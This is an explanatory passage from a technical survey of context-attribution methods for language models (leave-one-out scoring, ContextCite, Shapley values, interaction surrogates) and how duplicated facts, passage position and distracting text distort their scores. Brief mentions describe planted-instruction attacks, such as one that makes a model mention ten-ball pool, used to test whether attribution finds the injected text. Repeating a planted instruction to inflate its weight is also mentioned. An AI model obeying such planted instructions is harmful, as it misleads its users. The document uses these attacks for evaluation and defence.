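With this kernel, the fitted weights estimate Shapley values. The kernel gives much more weight to very short and nearly complete contexts than to others. For 98 sentences, contexts that keep exactly one sentence or all but one account for about a fifth of the kernel's total weight, excluding the full and empty contexts. Coin tosses almost never produce such contexts; more than 99% of the contexts they produce keep between 35 and 63 sentences.

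Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two methods by their *top-k drop*, which is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the tester removes the $k$ highest-scored sources together. Removing ContextCite's top sources consistently caused a larger fall than removing Kernel SHAP's, especially when both methods had few runs. A plausible reason is that Kernel SHAP's kernel favors contexts that keep only one sentence, which give little information about the other 97, and contexts that lack only one, which are just leave-one-out runs.

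Datamodels (Ilyas et al., 2022) are the method most similar to ContextCite. They also use a sparse linear formula, but to predict how a model's output on a test example would change if certain examples had been missing from its training data. The fitting procedure differs only in that datamodels remove a fixed share of the examples each time, while ContextCite draws uniformly from all possible combinations of sources to remove.

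### How well the formula predicts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the linear formula's predictions against actual results for randomly chosen examples from three datasets, using 256 runs for each fit, and found the formula broadly accurate. Accurate predictions could still come with misleading scores. The researchers' tests with planted instructions help check the scores because the right source is known in advance. One attack changed the model's output in 91 documents, and ContextCite gave its highest score to the planted text in 90 of them. It did slightly worse on two smaller sets of about 20 documents each, ranking the planted text first in 85% to 90% of cases. Some of the misses were attacks that had only partly worked, such as an instruction to mention ten-ball pool that added one wrong detail to an otherwise normal answer.

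The formula predicts the effects of random removals less accurately when the sources are single words than when they are sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. ContextCite still did at least as well as the other methods they tried, and the word it scored highest could be very precise, such as "26" for a statement about a 26-yard field goal. They suggest two reasons for the lower accuracy. A statement may depend on many words at once, which weakens the case for sparsity, and words depend on each other more than sentences do, which weakens the case for a linear formula. More runs would help only with the first problem.

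They recommend that users test each fit by holding out a few of the random runs, as in the last four rows of the Harnfield table, and checking how well the formula predicts them. If it predicts them badly, the scores for that response are unreliable. This check takes little compute and needs no human labels. But the held-out contexts also lack about half of their sources, so a formula that predicts them well could still be wrong about the nearly complete contexts that resemble the original prompt. A few held-out runs that remove only one or two sources would test that directly.

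Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that this method takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response. One set of runs serves every statement in the response, so scoring a second statement takes almost no extra compute. Each run processes only about half of the context, so by the counting method used above, 32 runs process about as many tokens as 16 full contexts, compared with 97 for leave-one-out scoring of 98 sentences.

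ContextCite saves few runs over leave-one-out scoring when the context is short. The average CNN DailyMail article has 32 sentences, so the two methods take about the same number of runs. The longest article in TyDi QA has 872 sentences, and ContextCite would need less than a twentieth as many runs as leave-one-out scoring if 32 were still enough.

### Choosing removals more cleverly

ContextCite chooses all of its removals in advance, whereas the bandit method of Pan and colleagues chooses them as results come in. The bandit method fits the same kind of linear formula but also tracks how uncertain each weight is. It chooses removals by Thompson sampling, which means that before each run it draws a random but plausible value for every weight and keeps the sources whose drawn values are positive. Sources that clearly help are nearly always kept, while uncertain ones are kept in some runs and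 removed in others until the results show whether they help.

Pan and colleagues compared it with SHAP and ContextCite using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 40 runs per response. These are the falls in log-probability after removing the five highest-scored segments:

| Dataset | Bandit method | SHAP | ContextCite | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotpot QA | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
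| CNN DailyMail | 1.129 | 1.041 | 1.025 | 0.389 |
| TyDi QA | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.631 | 0.373 |

SHAP beats ContextCite here, the opposite of what Cohen-Wang and colleagues found. Pan and colleagues think this is because LASSO needs more runs to pick out the right sources. Their setup may also have contributed, because ContextCite fitted the logit, as in its official code, while the other two methods fitted the average log-probability per token, which is closer to what the test measured. The advantage of choosing removals adaptively shrinks as runs are added, and SHAP had nearly caught up by 60 runs. Pan and colleagues warn that their method can settle on a poor answer if it stops exploring too early, and they expect SHAP and ContextCite to do as well or better with many runs.

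With only a few documents, there is less need for a sophisticated method. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses Kernel SHAP on whole retrieved documents, with ten runs per document or one for every possible combination, whichever is fewer. Five documents need 32 runs, which cover every combination, and ten documents need 100. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of sources, so the Antarctica context would need 980.

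### Adding interactions to the formula

A linear formula cannot represent sources that matter only in combination. Suppose a response has a logit of 2 when two passages are both present and −4 otherwise. The best linear fit gives each passage a weight of 3. It predicts −5.5 when neither passage is present, −2.5 when one is, and 0.5 when both are, so every prediction is off by 1.5. More runs would not fix this, but the fit would be exact with an extra term that added 1.5 when the passages were both present or both absent and subtracted 1.5 when only one was present.

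*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) builds surrogates out of such terms, for pairs and larger groups as well as single sources. In the phrase "never fails to impress", for example, a linear formula gives "never" and "fails" separate positive weights, although the positive meaning comes from the two together. Finding the right groups is difficult because 100 sources form about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few of them matter. It takes its removal patterns from error-correcting codes, which were designed to recover messages from noisy signals, and uses their mathematics to identify the important groups. On long inputs, its predictions were up to 20% more accurate than those of methods that score sources separately, but it needs around 20,000 model runs for 100 sources.

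*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs by a factor of about ten. It reports that when a group of sources has a strong joint effect, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning this structure, so the method removes sources by coin toss, as ContextCite does, and fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each one corrects the errors of those before it. It then identifies the important groups from the trees. In the paper's tests, the accuracy of LASSO levelled off as runs were added, while that of the trees kept improving. This is good evidence that interactions, and not just a shortage of runs, limit the linear formula's accuracy.

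The benefit is less clear for ContextCite's users. Those comparisons used at least $2d \log_2 d$ runs, which is about 1,300 for 100 sources, or roughly 40 times the 32 runs ContextCite normally uses. A formula with more terms takes more runs to fit, so the linear one may still be the better choice with only 32.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) describes a nonlinear surrogate that takes about as long to fit as a linear one. It uses kernel regression, which predicts the result of a new removal from the results of similar ones. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the sources were worked examples in the prompt for sentiment classification and mathematical problems. The surrogate improved attribution accuracy by 18% over earlier methods.

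### Fitting once for many responses

ContextCite fits a new simple model for each response, even though the same language model produced them all. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* fits one simple model for all the responses. This model gives a weight to each attention head, one of the many components that control how much the language model draws on each earlier token. A source's score is the weighted sum of the heads' attention to it, and training adjusts the weights until these scores predict the results of random removals.

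The training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs. Separate fits at 32 runs per response would use that many runs after 2,000 responses. Once trained, the model scored a new response in less than half the time of a single pass through the language model. The scores were about as good as those from separate fits with many runs, even when the training examples came from a general set of instructions instead of the task at hand.

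A single fit makes sense for a service that handles many responses from one language model, but it has to be repeated for each new model. Separate fits are better for someone checking a few answers. They are also better for anyone who can't see inside the model, because the single fit needs the attention weights, while ContextCite needs only the probability of the response.

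## When several passages carry the same fact

In the Harnfield example, only passage 2 gave the year the bridge opened. Suppose instead that two retrieved passages, A and B, both give 1931. The model answers "1931" with probability 0.9 if it receives at least one of them, and with probability 0.1 if it receives neither. The logits of these probabilities are 2.197 and −2.197, which differ by 4.39.

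If the tester removes only passage A, passage B still supplies the year, so the probability stays at 0.9. The same happens if the tester removes only B. Both passages therefore get a leave-one-out score of zero, as an unrelated passage would, even though removing both lowers the logit by 4.39. Trinh and colleagues point out that knowledge from training acts as another copy of the fact, which is one reason a useful passage can score low.

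Copies also distort the ranking of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that no method can beat leave-one-out scoring on top-k drop when $k$ is 1, because the two then measure the same thing. When $k$ is 2, leave-one-out scoring can do very badly. It would rank any two passages with slight effects above A and B. Removing those two passages would hardly change the answer, while removing A and B would cut its probability to a ninth.

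### What a linear formula does with copies

Removing passages at random works better, because some of the shortened contexts lack both copies. Fitting the linear formula without a penalty to all four combinations of keeping or removing A and B gives a weight of 2.20 for each passage and a constant of −1.10.

| Passages kept | $f(v)$ | Logit | Predicted logit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.30 | +1.10 |
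| A only | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| B only | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| neither | 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.10 | +1.10 |

The formula's prediction is off by 1.10 for every combination of passages, because it has to add the same amount for the second copy as for the first, even though the second copy adds nothing. The scores still look sensible because the two weights add up to 4.39, the effect of removing both passages.

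With three copies, each weight falls to 1.10, and the total of 3.30 is less than the full effect of 4.39. A copy changes the answer only when the other two are absent. Coin tosses remove both in a quarter of the contexts, so each weight is a quarter of 4.39. With $m$ copies, each weight is $4.39 / 2^{m-1}$. With eight copies, each weight would be 0.03, small enough for a LASSO penalty of 0.01 to set all eight to zero.

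### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. A passage's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it raises the logit, over all possible orders of adding the passages to an empty context. TracLLM estimates this average from a few random orders. Whichever of A and B comes first raises the logit by 4.39, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 2.20. With three copies, each comes first in a third of the orders and gets 1.46, so the total stays at 4.39.

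If $D$ is the set of $d$ passages and $g(S)$ is the logit when the model receives only the passages in $S$, the Shapley value of passage $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \left[ g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S) \right]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in $S$ come before passage $i$.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists four conditions that together determine this rule. The scores must add up to the gain from the whole context over an empty one. Two passages that have the same effect in every combination must get the same score, and a passage that never has an effect must get zero. If one measure of the output is the sum of two others, each passage's score must be the sum of its scores on those two. Leave-one-out scoring meets all but the first condition. With two copies of a fact, its scores add up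 to zero.

Exact Shapley values meet all four conditions even when documents interact. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the conditions generally fail for retrieved documents, because documents interact and their effects on the response's log-probability don't add up. This seems to misread the last condition, which concerns adding two measures of the output, not the effects of two documents. Interactions still make the values harder to interpret, because a single number per passage can't show whether the passage duplicated another or was needed in combination with it.

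The main obstacle to computing exact Shapley values is the number of runs. Each combination of passages needs its own run, so six passages take 64 runs, ten take 1,024 and twenty take about a million. Nematov and colleagues computed exact values for ten documents per question, five of which could contribute to the answer, and compared them with approximations that used 32, 64 or 100 runs. According to Patel and colleagues, the experiments favored Kernel SHAP over the other Shapley approximations on accuracy and efficiency. Nematov and colleagues still found that redundant and complementary documents made the scores less accurate and harder to interpret.

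### Passages that only work together

An answer can also need two passages at once, which is the opposite of redundancy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alice or Charlie is taller, where one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 if it has both passages and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either passage lowers the logit of the right answer by 4.39, the same as removing both. Leave-one-out scoring therefore gives each passage a score equal to the whole effect, and the two scores add up to twice that effect.

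| Score of each passage | Two copies | Three copies | Two passages needed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (fall in logit) | 0 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Rise in logit when added to an empty context | 4.39 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.20 | 1.46 | 2.20 |
| Weight in an unpenalised linear fit | 2.20 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

The Shapley value and the linear fit both give each passage 2.20, whether the two passages are copies or are useful only together. To tell these cases apart, a tester can compare the fall from removing both passages with the sum of the falls from removing each one alone. The joint fall is larger than the sum for copies (4.39 against 0) and smaller for passages that are useful only together (4.39 against 8.79).

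Real questions can mix the two cases. Suppose the context says twice that Alice is taller than Bob and once that Bob is taller than Charlie. Leave-one-out scoring gives the single passage 4.39 and each of the two copies 0, so half of the reasoning seems to have no source. The Shapley values are 2.93 for the single passage and 0.73 for each copy. The answer needs both facts equally, but the two copies together get only a third of the credit.

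Wang and colleagues' method, TracLLM, averages only the largest rises, so it would tend to give every passage the full effect in all the cases in the table. With five random orders and only the largest rise kept, one of two copies would score zero only if the other came first in all five, a chance of 1 in 32. This suits a search for every passage that could have produced an output, but it would not suit dividing a fixed amount of credit, because the scores add up to more than the full effect.

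### How often documents repeat a fact

The size of the problem depends on how often documents repeat a fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One Fact, Many Places* for 420 questions from two benchmarks on long documents with charts and tables. The answer to one MMLongBench-Doc question is 92%, the largest percentage of voters who thought there had been more mudslinging in campaigns than before. The benchmark's annotators marked a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the number also appears in the text of that page and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34.

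Claude, a language model, annotated the questions by following a written protocol. For each question, it identified the facts the answer needs, then looked for other places in the document that state them, using text and number searches and reading the candidates. A *strict* copy had to give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" didn't count as a copy of 33%. Two people then checked 60 questions without seeing the model's labels. They confirmed strict copies in 28 of the 30 questions where the model had found them, and both found copies in 4 of the 30 where it had found none.

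In the main sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of questions had a strict copy outside the marked evidence. Correcting for the copies that the model missed would raise this to between 30% and 33%, but the correction is based on only 15 questions. Copies were far more common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions) than in tutorial slides (1 of 24).

### Masking one copy and masking all of them

Yuan and colleagues then tested how copies affect removal tests. They gave four models six pages at a time, always including the marked evidence and a copy of it on another page. They hid text by drawing grey boxes over it or, for the one model that read plain text, by replacing the lines with a placeholder. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly with nothing hidden.

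| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct with marked evidence hidden | Still correct with all copies hidden | No-copy questions still correct with marked evidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked evidence was hidden but became wrong when every copy of it was hidden. For these questions, a test that hides one region would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the document. The grey boxes themselves are unlikely to explain the errors, because hiding random text of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers.

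The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose inputs that always contained a copy. Such inputs do occur in practice. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, an ordinary keyword search returned both the marked page and a copy among its top five pages. The masking was also imperfect. After masking, GPT-6.1 Sol and InternVL3-8B answered more no-copy questions than the researchers' preset limit, mostly because the fact was still visible somewhere. Such leftover evidence keeps answers correct even when all known copies are hidden, which reduces the measured effect of copies.

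The same problem can affect benchmarks that use masking to decide what counts as evidence. DocAttriBench hides each element of a page in turn, marks the one whose removal most disturbs the answer, and filters out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues found that it kept 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of the questions with copies. They had no record of the filtering, so they can't be sure that copies caused the difference, but it would leave out more of the questions where single removals are least reliable.

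### ContextCite on documents with copies

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the questions that the text model had answered correctly, 25 with copies and 44 without. They used blocks of text as the sources and 64 or 128 random removals per fit. At 128 removals, the highest-ranked block of marked evidence had an average rank of 2.7 for questions without copies and 13.0 for questions with them. The second average is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3 to 29.

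When there was a copy, the marked block also received only about a third of the score it received without one. Together, all the blocks that stated the fact received about as much as a single block did in the questions without copies. The arithmetic above roughly predicts this, since each block should get half of the effect with two copies and a quarter with three. A reader can therefore still see from ContextCite's scores that the answer depends on the fact, but only by adding up the scores of all the copies. A reader who looks only at the highest-ranked sources may miss the copies.

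The rankings were still unstable with more removals. Scores from 64 and 128 removals had a rank correlation of only 0.46, and the top three blocks from each had between one and two in common on average. Yuan and colleagues therefore drew conclusions only from averages over many questions. The figures come from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and larger models may give steadier scores.

### Removing copies together

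If the tester knows which passages are copies, the simplest remedy is to remove them together as one source. Finding the copies by trial takes many tests. A context of 42 sentences has 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, and testing every pair would still miss a fact that appears three times. Nematov and colleagues could search for the group of documents whose joint removal lowers the log-probability most only because they had ten documents per question.

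Yuan and colleagues instead searched for copies by meaning. A vision-language model read the evidence and wrote down the fact it provided, along with its key numbers and phrases. A search picked out other blocks that might state the fact, and the same model checked each one. Hiding every block that passed the check left 32% to 38% of answers correct. Hiding only the marked evidence left 76% to 86% correct, and hiding all the known copies left 20% to 24%. Hiding every block that contained a key number or phrase, without the check, lowered accuracy at least as much, but it hid three times as much of the page, and only about a quarter of the extra blocks were real copies.

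The check found about half of the pages that contained a copy, short of the researchers' target of 70%. An answer that stays correct after this kind of removal may therefore still depend on the document.

### How much credit a copy deserves

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated text should get no credit. Otherwise, they say, duplicates can look like independent sources that agree, and someone who plants a false instruction can make it seem more important by repeating it. Their score, RISE, measures the information each source provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides, and divides it by the total for all sources.

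Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with three people giving directions to a café. One says to turn left, another repeats this, and the third says to turn right. The traveller turns left, and Sengupta and colleagues want the credit to go to the person who spoke first. But RISE scores don't depend on order, and each person who said "left" adds nothing once the other is included. Their own proof gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, as in leave-one-out scoring. This also contradicts their claim that adding redundant text leaves the original sources' scores unchanged, since a source with a positive score would drop to zero once an exact copy was added.

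Dividing each passage's score by the total can exaggerate the effect of an unrelated passage. If both copies of the fact score zero and an unrelated passage has a tiny effect, that passage gets nearly all the credit.

Patel and colleagues want to pay publishers whose pages contribute to an AI search engine's answers, so they need a rule for splitting credit. Their method, MaxShapley, uses a language model to break the answer into key points and rate from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. For each point, a group of sources is worth as much as its highest-rated member. Under that assumption, computing exact Shapley values takes only a sort and some arithmetic. If two sources support a point with ratings of 0.9 and 0.5, they split the first 0.5 equally and the better source keeps the other 0.4, so they get 0.65 and 0.25. Two identical sources rated 0.9 would get 0.45 each.

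On the MuSiQue dataset, with six sources per question, MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to agree equally well with human judgments of which sources were relevant. MaxShapley uses fewer tokens because it doesn't run any removals. Its scores therefore measure which sources support the answer (corroborative attribution), so a passage that the model ignored can still get credit. MaxShapley also treats sources for the same point as substitutes. In the example about Alice and Charlie, neither passage supports the conclusion without the other, so both might get low ratings unless the language model splits the reasoning into separate points.

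If payments are based on Shapley values, whether exact or from MaxShapley, a publisher can increase its share by posting duplicates, because identical sources split the credit equally. For example, if two publishers have the same fact and one posts a second copy, that publisher's share rises from a half to two thirds.

### Which copy the model read

Removing all the copies shows that an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that hiding A, B or both can't show this either. In the Harnfield example, the results would be the same whether the model had read only A, only B or some of each, provided it could switch to the other when one was missing.

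Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on passages that disagree, because the answer then shows which passage the model followed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such a test, which checks whether an explanation method ranks words from the passage the model used above words from the other one. The best method, MechLight, did so consistently. The second-best often favored the later passage in long prompts, even when the model had answered from the earlier one. A method that passes this test might also work when passages state the same fact, but no removal test could confirm that.

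## Position, length and coherence: what else a deletion changes

The two prompts compared in a deletion test differ in more than the missing passage. Suppose a prompt has ten passages of 100 tokens each, followed by the question, and the tester deletes passage 4. Passages 5 to 10 now begin 100 tokens earlier. Passages 1 to 3 stay in place but are 100 tokens closer to the question. The context is a tenth shorter. If another passage referred back to passage 4, that reference now points to a different passage or to nothing. Any of these changes can alter the probability of the answer, even if passage 4 contained nothing useful.

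### References that lose their target

In the example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deleting the sentence about Charlie living in New York makes "he" refer to John in the sentence about sometimes visiting San Francisco. This raises or lowers the deleted sentence's score, depending on the question.

If the question is which city Charlie sometimes visits, and the model answers "San Francisco", the deletion removes the only link between Charlie and that city. The answer becomes much less probable, so the sentence gets a high score although it never mentions San Francisco. The model does need the sentence to work out who "he" is, but the high score doesn't mean that the answer rests on Charlie's living in New York. If the question is instead who visits San Francisco, and the model misreads the text and answers "John", the deletion makes this wrong answer correct in the new prompt. Its probability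 rises, and the sentence gets a negative score.

Real contexts contain many such links. In the Hotpot QA example about Steven Wilson, the sentence with the album's release date begins "It was released by Kscope Music Records", and the one with the link to King Crimson begins "He has also worked with". Neither names its subject. If the sentence introducing the album were deleted, "it" would come right after a sentence about a band's tour to promote a different album, *THRAK*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of keeping a document's title while any of its sentences survives helps here, because the title would still separate the two sentences. The rule doesn't protect a long article with one title at the top in this way.

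Removing sentences at random breaks more links between sentences than leaving out one sentence at a time. If each sentence is kept with probability one half, a sentence that begins with a pronoun appears without the sentence before it in a quarter of the runs. A context with 20 such sentences would have five broken links per run on average. A sentence and the one it depends on have an effect only when both are present, so the linear formula splits their joint effect between them.

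Numbered passages cause a similar problem when the response contains citation markers. Suppose the model answers the Harnfield question with "1931 (passage 2)". If the tester deletes passage 1, about the ferry, and renumbers the rest, the passage with the date becomes passage 1. The model is now more likely to cite "1" than the "2" in the original response. If the probability of the "2" falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the log-probability of the response falls by 2.94, and the ferry passage looks decisive. Deleting any passage listed before the cited one would have a similar effect, but deleting a later one would not.

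Keeping the original numbers avoids the error, but the list then jumps from 1 to 3, and a phrase such as "as passage 2 explains" may refer to a passage that is no longer there. This is usually the lesser problem. The tester can also exclude the markers from the scored tokens.

### Passages that move

Language models don't use every part of a long prompt equally well. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and six co-authors, described a U-shaped pattern in which models answered best when the document with the answer came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, measured the pattern again with 20 documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. These are the percentages of questions that Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, answered correctly, as judged by a larger model:

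| Questions | Answer in 1st document | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 452 development questions | 62.8 | 53.3 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 63.5 |
| 735 test questions | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |

Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters also did worse with information in the middle of the prompt. Ma and colleagues cite two common explanations. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens are visible to more of the prompt and come to attract a lot of attention. Many models also encode position in a way that weakens attention over distance, which favours text near the question. A deletion changes both where the remaining text falls in the order and how far it is from the question.

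The effect of position differs between models, so a tester can't correct for it with one fixed curve. *Lost at the End* (2026) moved only the passage with the answer, keeping the other passages and their order the same, and found that models that answer questions about images favoured early passages instead of showing a U-shaped pattern. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) estimates how strongly a slant in the document at each position carries over into the answer. Llama relied most on early positions, Mistral on early and late ones, and Qwen more evenly across positions. The pattern changed for gender bias, where Qwen relied more on later documents. The influence of any single position fell as the number of documents grew.

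Deleting one passage moves the later ones up one place, which usually matters little. In the first row of the table, accuracy falls by 9.5 points between the 1st and 5th documents, or about 2.4 points per place if the fall is even. The effect is probably largest near the ends of the list. Even an irrelevant passage can get a nonzero score because of its position. If passage 1 is irrelevant and passage 2 contains the answer, deleting passage 1 puts the answer first, where the model uses it more reliably. The answer's probability rises and passage 1 gets a negative score. If passage 2 instead contains a competing answer, the same deletion puts that answer first, the original answer becomes less probable, and passage 1 gets a positive score.

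Removing passages at random doesn't average out the effect of position, because the remaining passages stay in their original order. Among the runs that keep passage 2, it comes first in about half, and these are exactly the runs without passage 1. A regression therefore includes the effect of passage 2 moving to first place in its estimate for passage 1.

There is some direct evidence that order makes leave-one-out scores worse. *PICASO* (2025) describes a way to process passages separately and merge the results so that their order doesn't matter. It uses Mamba, a type of language model that summarises what it has read in a fixed-size state instead of attending to earlier tokens. On MS MARCO, a dataset of search questions, leave-one-out scores identified relevant passages more precisely with this method than when the passages followed one another in a single prompt. The experimenters attribute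 this to removing bias from arbitrary order. But reading passages separately also stops each one from affecting how the model reads the next, so order may not be the whole explanation.

### A shorter prompt with fewer distractions

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of including text in a prompt that is irrelevant to the question and offers no rival answer. They put a sentence before an unfinished statement, such as "The capital of Germany is", and recorded the change in the model's raw score for the correct next word. Papers on model internals call this score a logit, but it is different from the log-odds in earlier sections. The model converts it into a probability by comparing it with the scores of all other tokens.

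The sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. Deleting either sentence would reverse its effect. But "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score by 1.8, although it contains no information about Germany. The France sentence acts as an example of the kind of answer wanted, so deleting it would make "Berlin" look as if it depended on a fact about France.

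A fall in the correct word's raw score doesn't always make the word less probable, because the scores of other words may fall too. Its lead over the strongest competitor is a better guide. Kukreja and colleagues tested five models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct word's score by 1.45 on average in Llama 3.1 but reduced its lead by only 0.28. In Qwen 2.5, the lead grew by 0.33. Adding a paragraph of about 100 tokens reduced the lead in all five models, by 0.73 to 1.26. Deleting a long irrelevant passage should therefore usually raise the probability of a correct answer, while deleting a short one could raise or lower it.

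The researchers traced part of the harm to a small number of attention heads. When the prompt contains only the question, these heads draw on the question. When irrelevant text comes first, some of their attention moves to that text, and the question contributes less to the answer. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the context recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

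Part of this effect may come simply from adding text. When Kukreja and colleagues compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, the heads still promoted words from the irrelevant text, but much of the difference in their support for the right answer disappeared. The harm was about the same whether the irrelevant text came before, after or in the middle of the question. It stopped growing once the text reached about 50 tokens, in tests of up to 300. If this held for long contexts in general, deleting one irrelevant passage out of twenty would hardly matter.

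Text that resembles the evidence behaves differently. For questions from Hotpot QA, Kukreja and colleagues kept the two paragraphs that support the answer and added other Wikipedia paragraphs that don't. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers:

| Model | No added paragraphs | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
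| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Accuracy kept falling well beyond 50 tokens of added text, and Llama's accuracy halved between four and six added paragraphs. These are small base models, not trained to follow instructions, so the size of the drops probably doesn't carry over to current assistants. Larger models still have the weakness in some form. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from all six frontier laboratories lost accuracy when the experimenters buried the evidence. Burying evidence usually changes both its position and the amount of surrounding text, so this result doesn't show which change lowered accuracy.

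Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, came closer to separating the two. They asked models such as Gemma 2 questions that depended on a cue, such as whether the bank in "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." is a geographical feature. Adding up to five random Wikipedia sentences before or after the cue sharply lowered accuracy. The researchers then kept the sentences in the prompt but stopped the other tokens from attending to them in some of the model's layers. Doing this in the early layers raised accuracy, although the prompt's length and the position of everything in it were unchanged. They suggest that the question's tokens read the word "bank" in the middle layers, and that the extra sentences can delay the model in working out which kind of bank it is until after that point.

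Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from real deletions. They had Llama 3 answer questions again using only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest for its original answer, and the answers improved on Hotpot QA and Natural Questions. The shortened context contained nothing new, so they suggest the model originally found the right sentences but misread them because of the irrelevant text around them.

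A negative leave-one-out score is easy to misread, because a passage can lower an answer's probability without containing evidence against it. For example, if an answer has probability 0.70 without a distracting passage and 0.50 with it, the passage's score is log 0.50 − log 0.70, or −0.34. A distractor can also have a positive score. If it led the model to a wrong answer, deleting it makes that answer less probable, and the positive score correctly reflects that the distractor was a cause.

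The larger problem is with useful passages, because deleting one also shortens the prompt. The score is then the loss from the missing content minus the gain from a shorter prompt, so it understates how much the content mattered. If the gain were the same for every passage, the ranking would not change, but every score would be too low. A weakly useful passage could score below zero or miss a threshold, such as a requirement that removing it halve the probability.

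### Comparing with the deletion of an irrelevant passage

The simplest control is to delete something that shouldn't matter and see what happens. The tester picks $m$ irrelevant passages $z_1, \dots, z_m$ of about the same length as the passage $s_i$ under test, and subtracts their average score:

$$\text{adjusted}(s_i) = \text{LOO}(s_i) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{LOO}(z_j)$$

Every leave-one-out score starts from the same log-probability for the full context, so that term cancels:

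$$\text{adjusted}(s_i) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{z_j\}, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

The adjusted score compares only shortened prompts, all of about the same length.

Suppose the search on the Harnfield question returns ten passages of similar length. Passage 2 gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened, and with all ten passages the model answers "1931" with probability 0.60. Passage 6 describes the opening ceremony but gives no year, and passage 9 is from the council's minutes. Passages 5, 7 and 8 are about other towns, so the tester uses them as controls. The numbers are illustrative.

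| Passage deleted | Probability of "1931" | Leave-one-out score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | | |
| 5 (control) | 0.66 | −0.10 | |
| 7 (control) | 0.63 | −0.05 | |
| 8 (control) | 0.69 | −0.14 | |
| 6 (ceremony) | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 9 (minutes) | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The average control score is −0.095, so deleting any passage of this length seems to help the answer a little. Relative to that baseline, deleting passage 6 cuts the answer's probability by 17%, about twice the 8% calculated from its raw score. Passage 9 now appears slightly useful instead of slightly harmful. But the control scores differ by up to 0.09, which is more than passage 9's adjusted score of 0.08, so three controls are too few to show that passage 9 matters.

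The sign of a score can decide how a method classifies a passage. Trinh and colleagues adapted AttriBoT to label each passage as either supporting the answer or covered by what the model already knew. They set negative scores to zero, divide each score by the total, and count a passage as support only if its share is at least the average. Passage 9 would get a share of zero under this rule, regardless of what its content contributed.

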